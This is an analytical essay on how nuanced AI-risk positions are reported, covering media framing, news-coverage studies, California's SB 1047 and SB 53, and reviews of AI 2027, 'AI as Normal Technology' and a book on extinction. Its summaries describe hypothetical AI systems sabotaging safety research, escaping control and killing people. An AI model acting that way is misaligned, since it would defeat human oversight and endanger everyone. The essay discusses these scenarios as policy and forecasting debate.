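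Newspapers then adopted "accelerationist" and "doomer" as neutral descriptions, although accelerationists chose that name for themselves and "doomer" is an insult used by opponents of the people it describes.

Andreessen published the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* a month before the dispute. It opens with "We are being lied to" and includes a list of enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas rather than bad people. The list begins with existential risk and goes on to include sustainability, social responsibility, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management, which the manifesto describes as names for a long "demoralization campaign" against technology and life. The precautionary principle and the ivory tower are also on the list. According to Prospect, the manifesto implies that anyone who slows AI down has the blood of future generations on their hands.

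Andreessen's list put both sides of the spring's quarrel into a single group. It placed a researcher who worked on biased hiring software and thought extinction was science fiction alongside someone who held the opposite view. The list also included "risk management", although a person can want AI developed quickly and still want someone to manage the risks. In the manifesto, Andreessen therefore opposed one kind of qualified position, but he objected to all of these ideas because he thought they slowed technology down, not because they were moderate.

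### Why news favours two sides

Journalists have long treated conflict as one of the things that make an event newsworthy. The technology writer Max Read (2023) admitted to feeling something like relief at the news of Altman's dismissal, because it would give him weeks of material. A year earlier, the collapse of FTX and Musk's takeover of Twitter had given him nearly three months of columns and several hundred new paying subscribers. Reporters can write at length about a conflict between two philosophies without any new facts. A loss of trust between four directors and a chief executive is also a conflict, but they can't say much about it if nobody will describe the incidents.

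Broadcasters have a practical reason to prefer guests with opposing views. A producer with eight minutes to fill wants the argument to start at once, and a label is enough to introduce each of two guests who disagree about everything. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is unlikely, that present harms are serious and that licensing is probably a mistake would need most of that time to explain their position.

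Balance, the professional norm of giving competing views a fair hearing, encourages the same choice. A reporter who can't judge whether AI might cause extinction can quote one person who thinks it might and one who doesn't, and can't easily be accused of bias. In climate coverage, pairing a scientist with a sceptic made a small minority look like half the field. AI experts really are divided, so pairing them is less misleading about how many hold each view. The main problem is that it leaves out other views.

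The Munk Debate, a public event held in Toronto in June 2023, is an example of this. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it, for quite different reasons.

LeCun expects machines to match human intelligence eventually, though not through today's language models, and trusts gradual development to keep them safe. Mitchell, who had criticised the alarm over GPT-2 in 2019, was much more doubtful than LeCun about how capable AI was. She didn't rule out an existential threat, but thought it speculative and a lower priority than the harms AI was already causing. She was probably closer to Bengio than to LeCun, her own teammate, on how far to trust technology companies, but the audience saw two teams because the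 motion didn't cover that question.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. Afterwards, 64% agreed and 36% disagreed. The organisers award victory to the team that gains votes, so the sceptics, LeCun and Mitchell, won. A newspaper could truthfully have reported either that the sceptics won or that most of the audience thought AI threatened human existence.

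A three-point change is small, and the vote doesn't show whether LeCun's optimism or Mitchell's scepticism produced it. The vote also left out most of what the audience thought. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both have voted for the motion, the first on the grounds that a 1% chance is a threat. Another person who put it at 1% could have voted against.

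### What studies of news coverage have measured

Two large studies have counted how often news articles associate AI with danger, and which dangers they mention. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India, published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after, ending in May 2023. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold, although the abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

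The study used frame semantics, which treats a sentence as a scene with roles in it. For example, "warn" describes a scene with a speaker, a message and perhaps an audience. A program labelled the scenes in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The share of articles with at least one danger-related scene rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other scenes.

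Two people then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences. But the share of articles that mentioned AGI stayed at about 1.9%, so the press became more alarmed without mentioning the technology doomers fear most proportionately more often.

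The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), looked for political differences across 7,893 articles published by 69 American news sites between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model summarised the harms in each article and sorted them into seven categories. The researchers then compared sites by their political bias ratings. The table gives the share of articles on left- and right-leaning sites that reported each of four kinds of risk.

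| Kind of risk | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning sites reported discrimination more often than left-leaning ones, but their complaints were often about bias against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning sites reported lenders' software rejecting applicants of colour and a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match. On the safety of AI systems themselves, right-leaning sites concentrated on extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning ones on unreliable products.

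These differences don't divide the sites into two camps either. The widest gap on socioeconomic and environmental harm was between the right-leaning sites and the moderately right-leaning ones, which reported such harm in 40.2% of their articles, more than any other group. The figures for the right-leaning sites are the least reliable, because they come from only about 460 articles. Both studies left out paywalled sites, including *The New York Times*.

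Neither study measured how much space qualified positions receive, and their methods would make that difficult. Ryazanov and colleagues analysed single sentences, but a qualified view often takes two. If an expert says that AI could cause a catastrophe and adds in the next sentence that this is unlikely, the first sentence counts as danger and the second may not count at all. Their "neutral" category also includes both sentences that balance risks against benefits and sentences that contain no clear risk. Allaham and colleagues kept only the harms from each article, so a balanced report and a frightening one could produce identical data.

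Anthis and colleagues suggested in 2026 that messages lose their conditions as they spread, but they didn't measure this either. To measure it, researchers would need to start with full statements by people with qualified views, such as interview transcripts or speeches, and count how many of the resulting articles kept the conditions. They would also need to check what articles cut from statements by people with unqualified views, since reporters shorten everyone's.

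## California's SB 1047: how a softened bill was received

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024 and softened it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill is a useful case because legislators published each version, including conditions that a news report may leave out, so anyone can compare what critics and supporters claimed with the text. Wiener also wasn't an AI developer, so nobody could read the bill as an advertisement for his own product, as many researchers had read OpenAI's warning about GPT-2.

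Some critics questioned the motives of the bill's backers. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that some feared regulatory capture by the largest AI companies. Garry Tan, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, dismissed a list of supporters linked to effective altruism with "EA just doing EA things." Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, compared the fight to the gang war in *West Side Story* and told Goldman, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

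### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that no existing model had reached the $100 million threshold.

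The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale by an AI system acting with little supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Developers of covered models would have had to:

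- secure the model against theft and be able to shut down any copies they controlled
- write a safety protocol, publish a redacted version and follow it
- test before release whether the model could cause a critical harm, and not release it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours

The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

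The bill left out bias, deepfakes and lost jobs. Andrew Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain, told Goldman he would rather see a law against deepfake pornography. Wiener replied that other Californian bills dealt with such harms, adding, "You can't do everything in one bill".

### What changed in August

Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so the overview is a supporter's account. For earlier provisions, the table also draws on *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

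| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Developers' yearly declaration | Certified under penalty of perjury | An ordinary statement of compliance |
| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion of a model named as remedies | Neither named |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency takes over its main tasks |
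| Supervisory board | Five members | Nine, with more safety and weapons expertise |
| Fine-tuning threshold | Computing power only | Also a permanent $10 million minimum |
| Fine-tuning of open models | Unclear whether other people's earlier work counted | Only one's own work counts |
| CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster | Run by a state department | Moved to the University of California |
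| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| How to judge that standard | No list of factors | Quality of the protocol and of risk investigations |
| Safety protocols and audit reports | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions |
| Prices for models and computing | Uniform public price list | No requirement |
| Details of specific tests | Due before training | Due before release |
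| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations |
| Auditors who knowingly mislead | No specific penalty | Civil penalties |
| Contractors' whistleblowing procedures | Each contractor needs its own | May use the developer's |
| Publishing whistleblower complaints | Attorney General may do so | Labor Commissioner may too |
| Harm done with a modified model | Original developer's responsibility unclear | Responsible only if its model caused or materially enabled the harm |
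| Exemption for public information | Any publicly accessible information | Only what an ordinary person could reasonably find |

Most of these changes softened the bill, but the rules on publication, auditors and public information became stricter. The final text also brought annual audits forward from 2028 to 2026, which Calvin's overview doesn't mention. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* judged that the new safety standard, "reasonable care", probably demanded less of developers, but that centuries of precedent made its meaning more certain.

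### Who moved

Anthropic changed its position. In July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if the legislature made all the changes it asked for. Wiener accepted several of them, including dropping the new regulator and the perjury clause. He kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the rule that data-centre operators must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model.

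On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this". Anthropic (2024) called the new version halfway between the original bill and the company's own proposal. Amodei also thought the bill drew so much opposition partly because its supporters took too long to worry about unnecessary burdens.

The same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, mainly because it thought the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the state board only to argue that the federal government should handle such matters. No amendment could have met that objection unless it left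 the subject to Congress.

| Actor | Before the amendments | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wouldn't support it without changes | Benefits probably exceed costs | Towards the bill |
| OpenAI | In talks with Wiener's staff | Opposed | Came out against it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Apparently still opposed | None apparent |
| Meta | Its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, was opposed | Company's concerns still reported | None apparent |
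| Academic critics | Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI ethics researchers | Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face liked the aim but not the wording | Unclear | Unclear |
| Groups wanting stronger rules | Sponsors in favour | Sponsors in favour, Consumer Watchdog critical | Some disappointment |

The evidence for the other actors is weaker. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set out its objections two weeks before the amendments. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile commentary written after the amendments, still described the firm as trying to kill the bill. A late August Reuters story in ThePrint reported Meta's complaint that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, but not whether Meta had written before or after the amendments.

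Academics were divided, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters. Researchers concerned with present harms were hardly visible in the dispute. The closest example in Goldman's article is Jernite, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. He welcomed the attempt to make developers more accountable, but noted that coalitions of researchers and publicly funded bodies also train large models.

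Some opponents remained opposed after Wiener amended the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that he had "amended substantially" but still saw "substantial problems". A week after the amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and asked Newsom to veto the bill.

Softening SB 1047 lost Wiener some goodwill among supporters of stricter regulation. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* complained that legislators had weakened the bill at Anthropic's suggestion and had also weakened a separate bill on discriminatory algorithms. This criticism was aimed at the compromise, but it was mild and came from one group, and SB 1047's sponsors continued to support the bill. The industry, by contrast, complained that the bill was too extreme.

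### Prison, start-ups and catastrophes

Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In an open letter on 1 July, Wiener (2024) called this a scare tactic. The claim had some basis, because an earlier version of the bill, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But Wiener pointed out that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest failure to foresee misuse wouldn't qualify.

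In its reply, a16z (2024) argued that Californian law requires only "willfulness", and that executives would have to guess which remote dangers to list. But the firm's own definition of willfulness includes knowing the relevant facts, and a developer who hasn't thought of a misuse doesn't know about it. In *SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners, the firm had claimed, more narrowly and accurately, that misrepresenting a model to the regulator could lead to jail. The perjury clause might well have led lawyers to recommend listing every conceivable risk, but it wouldn't have imprisoned people for bad predictions. The August amendments removed the clause, though existing law on false documents still covered lies to the state.

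The second claim was that the bill would hurt small start-ups. a16z pointed out that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not a company's total funding. The firm also warned that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would fall under the law. In the June version, however, the duties applied to developers, and someone who modified a model became a developer only by fine-tuning it with enough computing power. As evidence that the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations was low, a16z cited three existing models that exceeded it, including GPT-4. But those models had used that much computing power in their original training, for which the bill set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

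a16z was right, though, that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, and that from 2027 a regulator could have lowered the computing threshold until smaller companies were covered. The $10 million minimum fixed this. Wiener, for his part, was too categorical in saying that the bill didn't apply to start-ups, because it made no exception for a young company that spent over $100 million on one model.

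Start-ups could also have suffered indirectly if large developers had stopped releasing open models for fear of being held responsible for what others did with them. It is impossible to tell from the bill's text whether this would have happened, because it depends on how cautious the developers' lawyers would have been.

Supporters exaggerated as well. In the same letter of 1 July, Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But the committee's June analysis had described court orders in response to an "imminent risk", before any harm. Anthropic complained in its July letter that the state could also seek large penalties without harm, and Calvin's overview implies the same, since it presents the limit on penalties as a change. Wiener's description was still wrong after the amendments, because the final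 bill allowed penalties for harm to a person or to property well short of a catastrophe. Anthropic noted that the Attorney General could also still seek an injunction before any harm.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15, according to Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. In the veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons:

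- Regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.
- The bill ignored how people used a model. It set the same strict standards for basic functions as for critical decisions or sensitive data.
- Rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing, and should keep pace with the technology.

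Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only very expensive models, a compromise Wiener had made partly to reassure start-ups. Start-ups would have had a much stronger complaint if the bill had covered smaller models. Newsom's second objection is partly fair, because the duties applied to a covered model however customers used it, although they concerned only critical harms. On the third, the bill required the state to update the computing thresholds every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have remained.

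Newsom's veto message was itself a qualified position. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", which contradicts OpenAI's central argument. Neither point satisfied the bill's supporters. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill had mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

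### What SB 53 did differently

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It kept SB 1047's requirements to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, its protection for whistleblowers and its plan for a public computing cluster. But SB 53 was mainly a transparency law, whereas SB 1047 would also have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

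Legislators weakened SB 53 further as it went through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving a $100 million model. They exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removed protection for contractors who acted as whistleblowers, as Anthropic had asked Wiener to do in 2024. The committee also recorded that developers making less than $500 million got lighter reporting duties. By considering the size of the company as well as the size of the model, SB 53 addressed the worry about start-ups more directly than SB 1047 had.

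In 2024 Newsom faulted Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 for lacking a basis in evidence. After vetoing it, he convened a group of AI experts, and Wiener's office presented SB 53 as putting their recommendations into law. When Newsom received SB 53 a year later, he would have found it harder to make the same objection, because the bill drew on advice he had commissioned.

Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only hesitant approval, supported SB 53 alongside unions, civil-society organisations and AI safety groups. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). This vote is weak evidence of the effect of moderation, because the Senate had already passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 and voted on SB 53 before the Assembly's later concessions.

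SB 53 shows that a moderate bill can win support, including from Newsom, who had vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047. It doesn't show that moderation was the reason, because the bill's content and its link to the governor's experts changed together. Wiener had also made large concessions on SB 1047, and they didn't prevent the veto. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that had opposed SB 1047, opposed SB 53 too, even after the tenfold cut in the maximum penalty.

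## AI 2027, "AI as Normal Technology" and a book on extinction: how qualified arguments were reviewed

As with SB 1047, readers can compare what people said about three much-discussed works of 2025 with the texts themselves. In two of the three, the authors also stated how unsure they were. "AI 2027", released in April, is an almost month-by-month story in which AI systems escape human control. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published two weeks later, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is the least qualified of the three, but some of its reviewers held qualified positions.

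### What the authors of AI 2027 predicted

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the AI 2027 project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading American company in early 2027. It then speeds up research on its own successors, and within about a year AI is far better than people at every intellectual task. China steals the model, and staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. The story has two endings. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the company keeps racing and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people stay in control, with a good deal of luck.

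The AI Futures Project team wasn't confident that the events in *AI 2027* would happen that year. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, that everyone on the team had a later median, and that readers might think of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". The team kept the date partly because "it would be annoying to change". A footnote in *AI 2027* made the same point about the medians.

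The most likely year (the mode) and the median are easy to confuse. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. The forecaster also thinks there is a 70% chance that superhuman AI will arrive after 2027. A story can therefore show superhuman AI arriving in 2027, the most likely year, even if its authors think it will probably arrive later.

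The AI 2027 team was also unsure about the scenario's plot. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the specific goals they gave the AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would require so little of it. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The project also offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

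### How the date became the message

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and Kokotajlo appeared on programmes as different as *The New York Times*' Hard Fork and Glenn Beck's show. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* reports that Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer he had read the scenario.

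Lifland told AXRP that readers focused on the date more than the team had expected, partly because of the title. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median forecast. In effect, they were complaining that the title wasn't qualified enough, which is the opposite of attacking someone for being moderate.

The date caused more trouble when the forecasts changed. In January 2026 the authors objected to several news stories, including one in *The Guardian* headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors. Some stories implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new figure based on medians, and attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's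 median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The authors accepted some responsibility because they hadn't displayed their medians very prominently.

People who wanted AI developed quickly simplified the arguments too. In August 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser, posted that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. He meant predictions of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself and leaves its rivals behind, and he pointed out that the best models were performing about equally well. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) quoted the post and endorsed it in the headline. AI 2027 describes such a take-off, but not until 2027, so a close race in August 2025 couldn't refute it. The headline also left out Sacks' own qualification that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

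Critics of the AI industry also attacked *AI 2027*, for different reasons. In a review, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom *AI 2027* credits with looking at a draft, called it effective fiction "crafted to look like science". Later, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeated his earlier charge that such stories were "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic", and complained that popular podcasts had refused to let him reply. The marketing charge has some basis, since the project's chief operating officer also helps manage a fund that invested early in Anthropic. But Kokotajlo had broken publicly with OpenAI, and a story in which the leading AI company gets everyone killed seems poorly suited to promoting AI companies.

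Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who had criticised the extinction warnings of 2023, were openly scornful of AI 2027. The description of their podcast episode, *AGI: "Imminent", "Inevitable", and Inane* (2025), contains an accusation of "Sinophobia", which does address the scenario's content, since China is the thief in the story. In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, Emily Bender (2025) wrote that the pair were "intentionally quite derisive" about such texts. They derided the scenario as hype, so a more confident version would probably not have pleased them more.

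More technical criticism changed the authors' minds. Lifland credited two critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, with finding problems in the forecasting model, though he thought titotal too dismissive of scenarios in general. In July 2025, his median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Another harsh critic complained that the story was too normal. In a reply quoted in *AGI probably not 2027*, one of the authors agreed and called the critic's careful reading of the whole story "commendable and valuable and rare".

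### What "normal" was supposed to mean

The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a new AI method must pass through several slow stages before it changes much. Companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be similar, even if the models improve very fast.

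They describe this as their median outcome and say they can't be certain of it. They also accept a long list of risks:

- accidents and deliberate misuse, including cyberattacks
- mass job losses in particular occupations
- growing inequality and concentration of power
- surveillance and the weakening of democracy

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment (an AI causing disaster by pursuing the wrong goal) a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but research could find out. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk in this sense could turn out to be real, so the word is less dismissive than it sounds.

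The title was less carefully worded. In a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor denied that they meant "nothing to see here, move along". They thought "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it wouldn't have shown that they were arguing against people who treat AI as an exception. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a reader asked how "normal" could describe systems that might advise chief executives on most of their big decisions. A year after publication, Thompson (2026) still felt the need to explain in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Narayanan and Kapoor hadn't called AI boring.

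Some readers who agreed with "AI as Normal Technology" misread it. Interest in the essay jumped after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor found the surge strange, because their argument doesn't depend on models getting worse or reaching a limit. In an admiring review in Jotwell, a legal scholar called the title a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase". The reviewer correctly explained that the essay opposed only aggressive safety laws such as SB 1047, and not laws on deepfakes or lost jobs, but the title alone doesn't convey that distinction.

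Narayanan and Kapoor's most detailed critics shared many of the fears behind AI 2027. In AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander disputed six of their claims and thanked them for their willingness to debate. They called this a good-faith effort that "mostly talks past us". For example, they had predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections. Alexander replied that there was no evolutionary pressure for people to become the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor count a person's training and tools as part of human ability, so an argument about biological limits didn't address their claim. In *AI is not normal technology*, another critic thought they were probably right about jobs in 2035 but wrong about much else, especially biological weapons.

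These disagreements are about content and are fairly polite. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw little value in a middle position between their view and AI 2027. They warned that mixing the two could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because each rests on a different account of how technology affects society. Whether someone is in the middle also depends on who else is in the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor thought only people in Silicon Valley would regard them as sceptics, and suggested that moderates might find the essay "is already the middle ground".

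### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025 a Georgetown University research centre held a two-day workshop at which Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for short-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint text, and the others rewrote it until they all accepted it. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk that November.

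The text depends on a definition. By "strong AGI" the authors mean AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that it wouldn't be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. Their other points of agreement were that:

- AI systems may soon match experts on most existing tests, yet still fail at booking a flight in 2029
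- strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet
- nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend
- AI must not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons
- developers should face independent audits and protect whistleblowers
- governments need more technical expertise
- the spread of AI through the economy is generally good
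- a secret, rapid jump in AI capabilities would be dangerous

The AI 2027 team accepted the date only "barely". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen then had median forecasts of 2030, 2035 and 2033. The two teams still disagreed about what would happen once AI could do AI research. Kokotajlo's team expected progress to accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected the need for real-world data and testing to hold it back. They also disagreed about whether people could control a very powerful AI whose alignment they hadn't solved.

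Both teams could sign the joint text without moderating their long-term forecasts because it asked about the next few years, where the two forecasts overlap. The text also shows how much the titles had left out, since someone who knew only those would expect the teams to agree on almost nothing. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a policy research organisation, tried a different approach in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They started from conditions they thought any good outcome would need, such as enough stability between rival powers.

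### A book whose title is its thesis

Yudkowsky and Soares mean their title more literally than the other authors mean theirs. Their claim is conditional on someone building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, and they don't say when this will happen. They argue that developers grow AI through training and don't design its goals, so a superintelligence would almost certainly want something other than what its makers intended, and would take the resources people need to live. They also argue that nobody would get a second try. They propose an international halt backed by military force, much as Yudkowsky did in 2023.

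Several reviewers who shared the authors' fear of AI accepted that it might take over, but did not think the book's premises showed that it almost certainly would. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, found the book disappointing. He thought its argument slid from an AI having imperfect goals to it having catastrophic ones. He also thought a halt was unlikely to happen and could do harm if governments handled it badly. Clara Collier, who edits *Asterisk*, objected that the argument relied on a sudden leap in AI's abilities that the authors hardly defended. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, where Soares is president, replied that she had misread the book and that its argument would work even if progress were gradual.

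*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) was a more hostile reply from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They began by noting that critics said their work would "destroy the world". Their main objection, as the title suggests, was that no observation could count against the book's story. A reader who defended Yudkowsky answered that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who would accept only empirical evidence. Both sides have a point. Nobody can safely test what a superintelligence would do to humanity, but researchers can use existing models to test earlier steps in the argument, such as whether training gives AI systems goals their developers didn't want.

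People can support a pause without being certain that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. Lifland, for example, thinks it would more likely than not leave some people alive, but by late 2026 he too was calling for a pause.

### What happened to opinions at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used a survey to measure how people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 responded to the book's argument. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing might understand human values unusually well. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

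About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but it could move only in jumps because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the study used the midpoint of each. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the respondents didn't change their answer.

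| Knowledge of the topic beforehand | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the topic before. The newcomers moved towards Soares, while the self-described experts didn't. Only two experts moved down, so the apparent reversal among them could easily be chance. Respondents also reported their prior knowledge only after the event, so someone whose mind the talk had changed might have decided in hindsight that they hadn't known much.

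The results don't show how a wider audience would respond. People who spend an evening at a talk with this title aren't typical of the public, or even of Harvard. Their median answer before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the audience completed both surveys, and the others may have reacted differently.

The study had no control group either. An hour of thinking about AI, or answering the same question twice, might have changed some answers. People may also have felt pressure to report more concern with the speaker in the room, though the survey was anonymous. To separate these effects from that of the argument, researchers would have to assign people at random to hear Soares, a sceptic or a talk on something else. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk, which is another reason for someone else to repeat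 it.

Still, most of the audience, like the qualified reviewers, seem to have taken the risk seriously without accepting that doom was nearly certain. After hearing the case for near-certain doom, 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but the typical estimate of that risk was well short of certainty.

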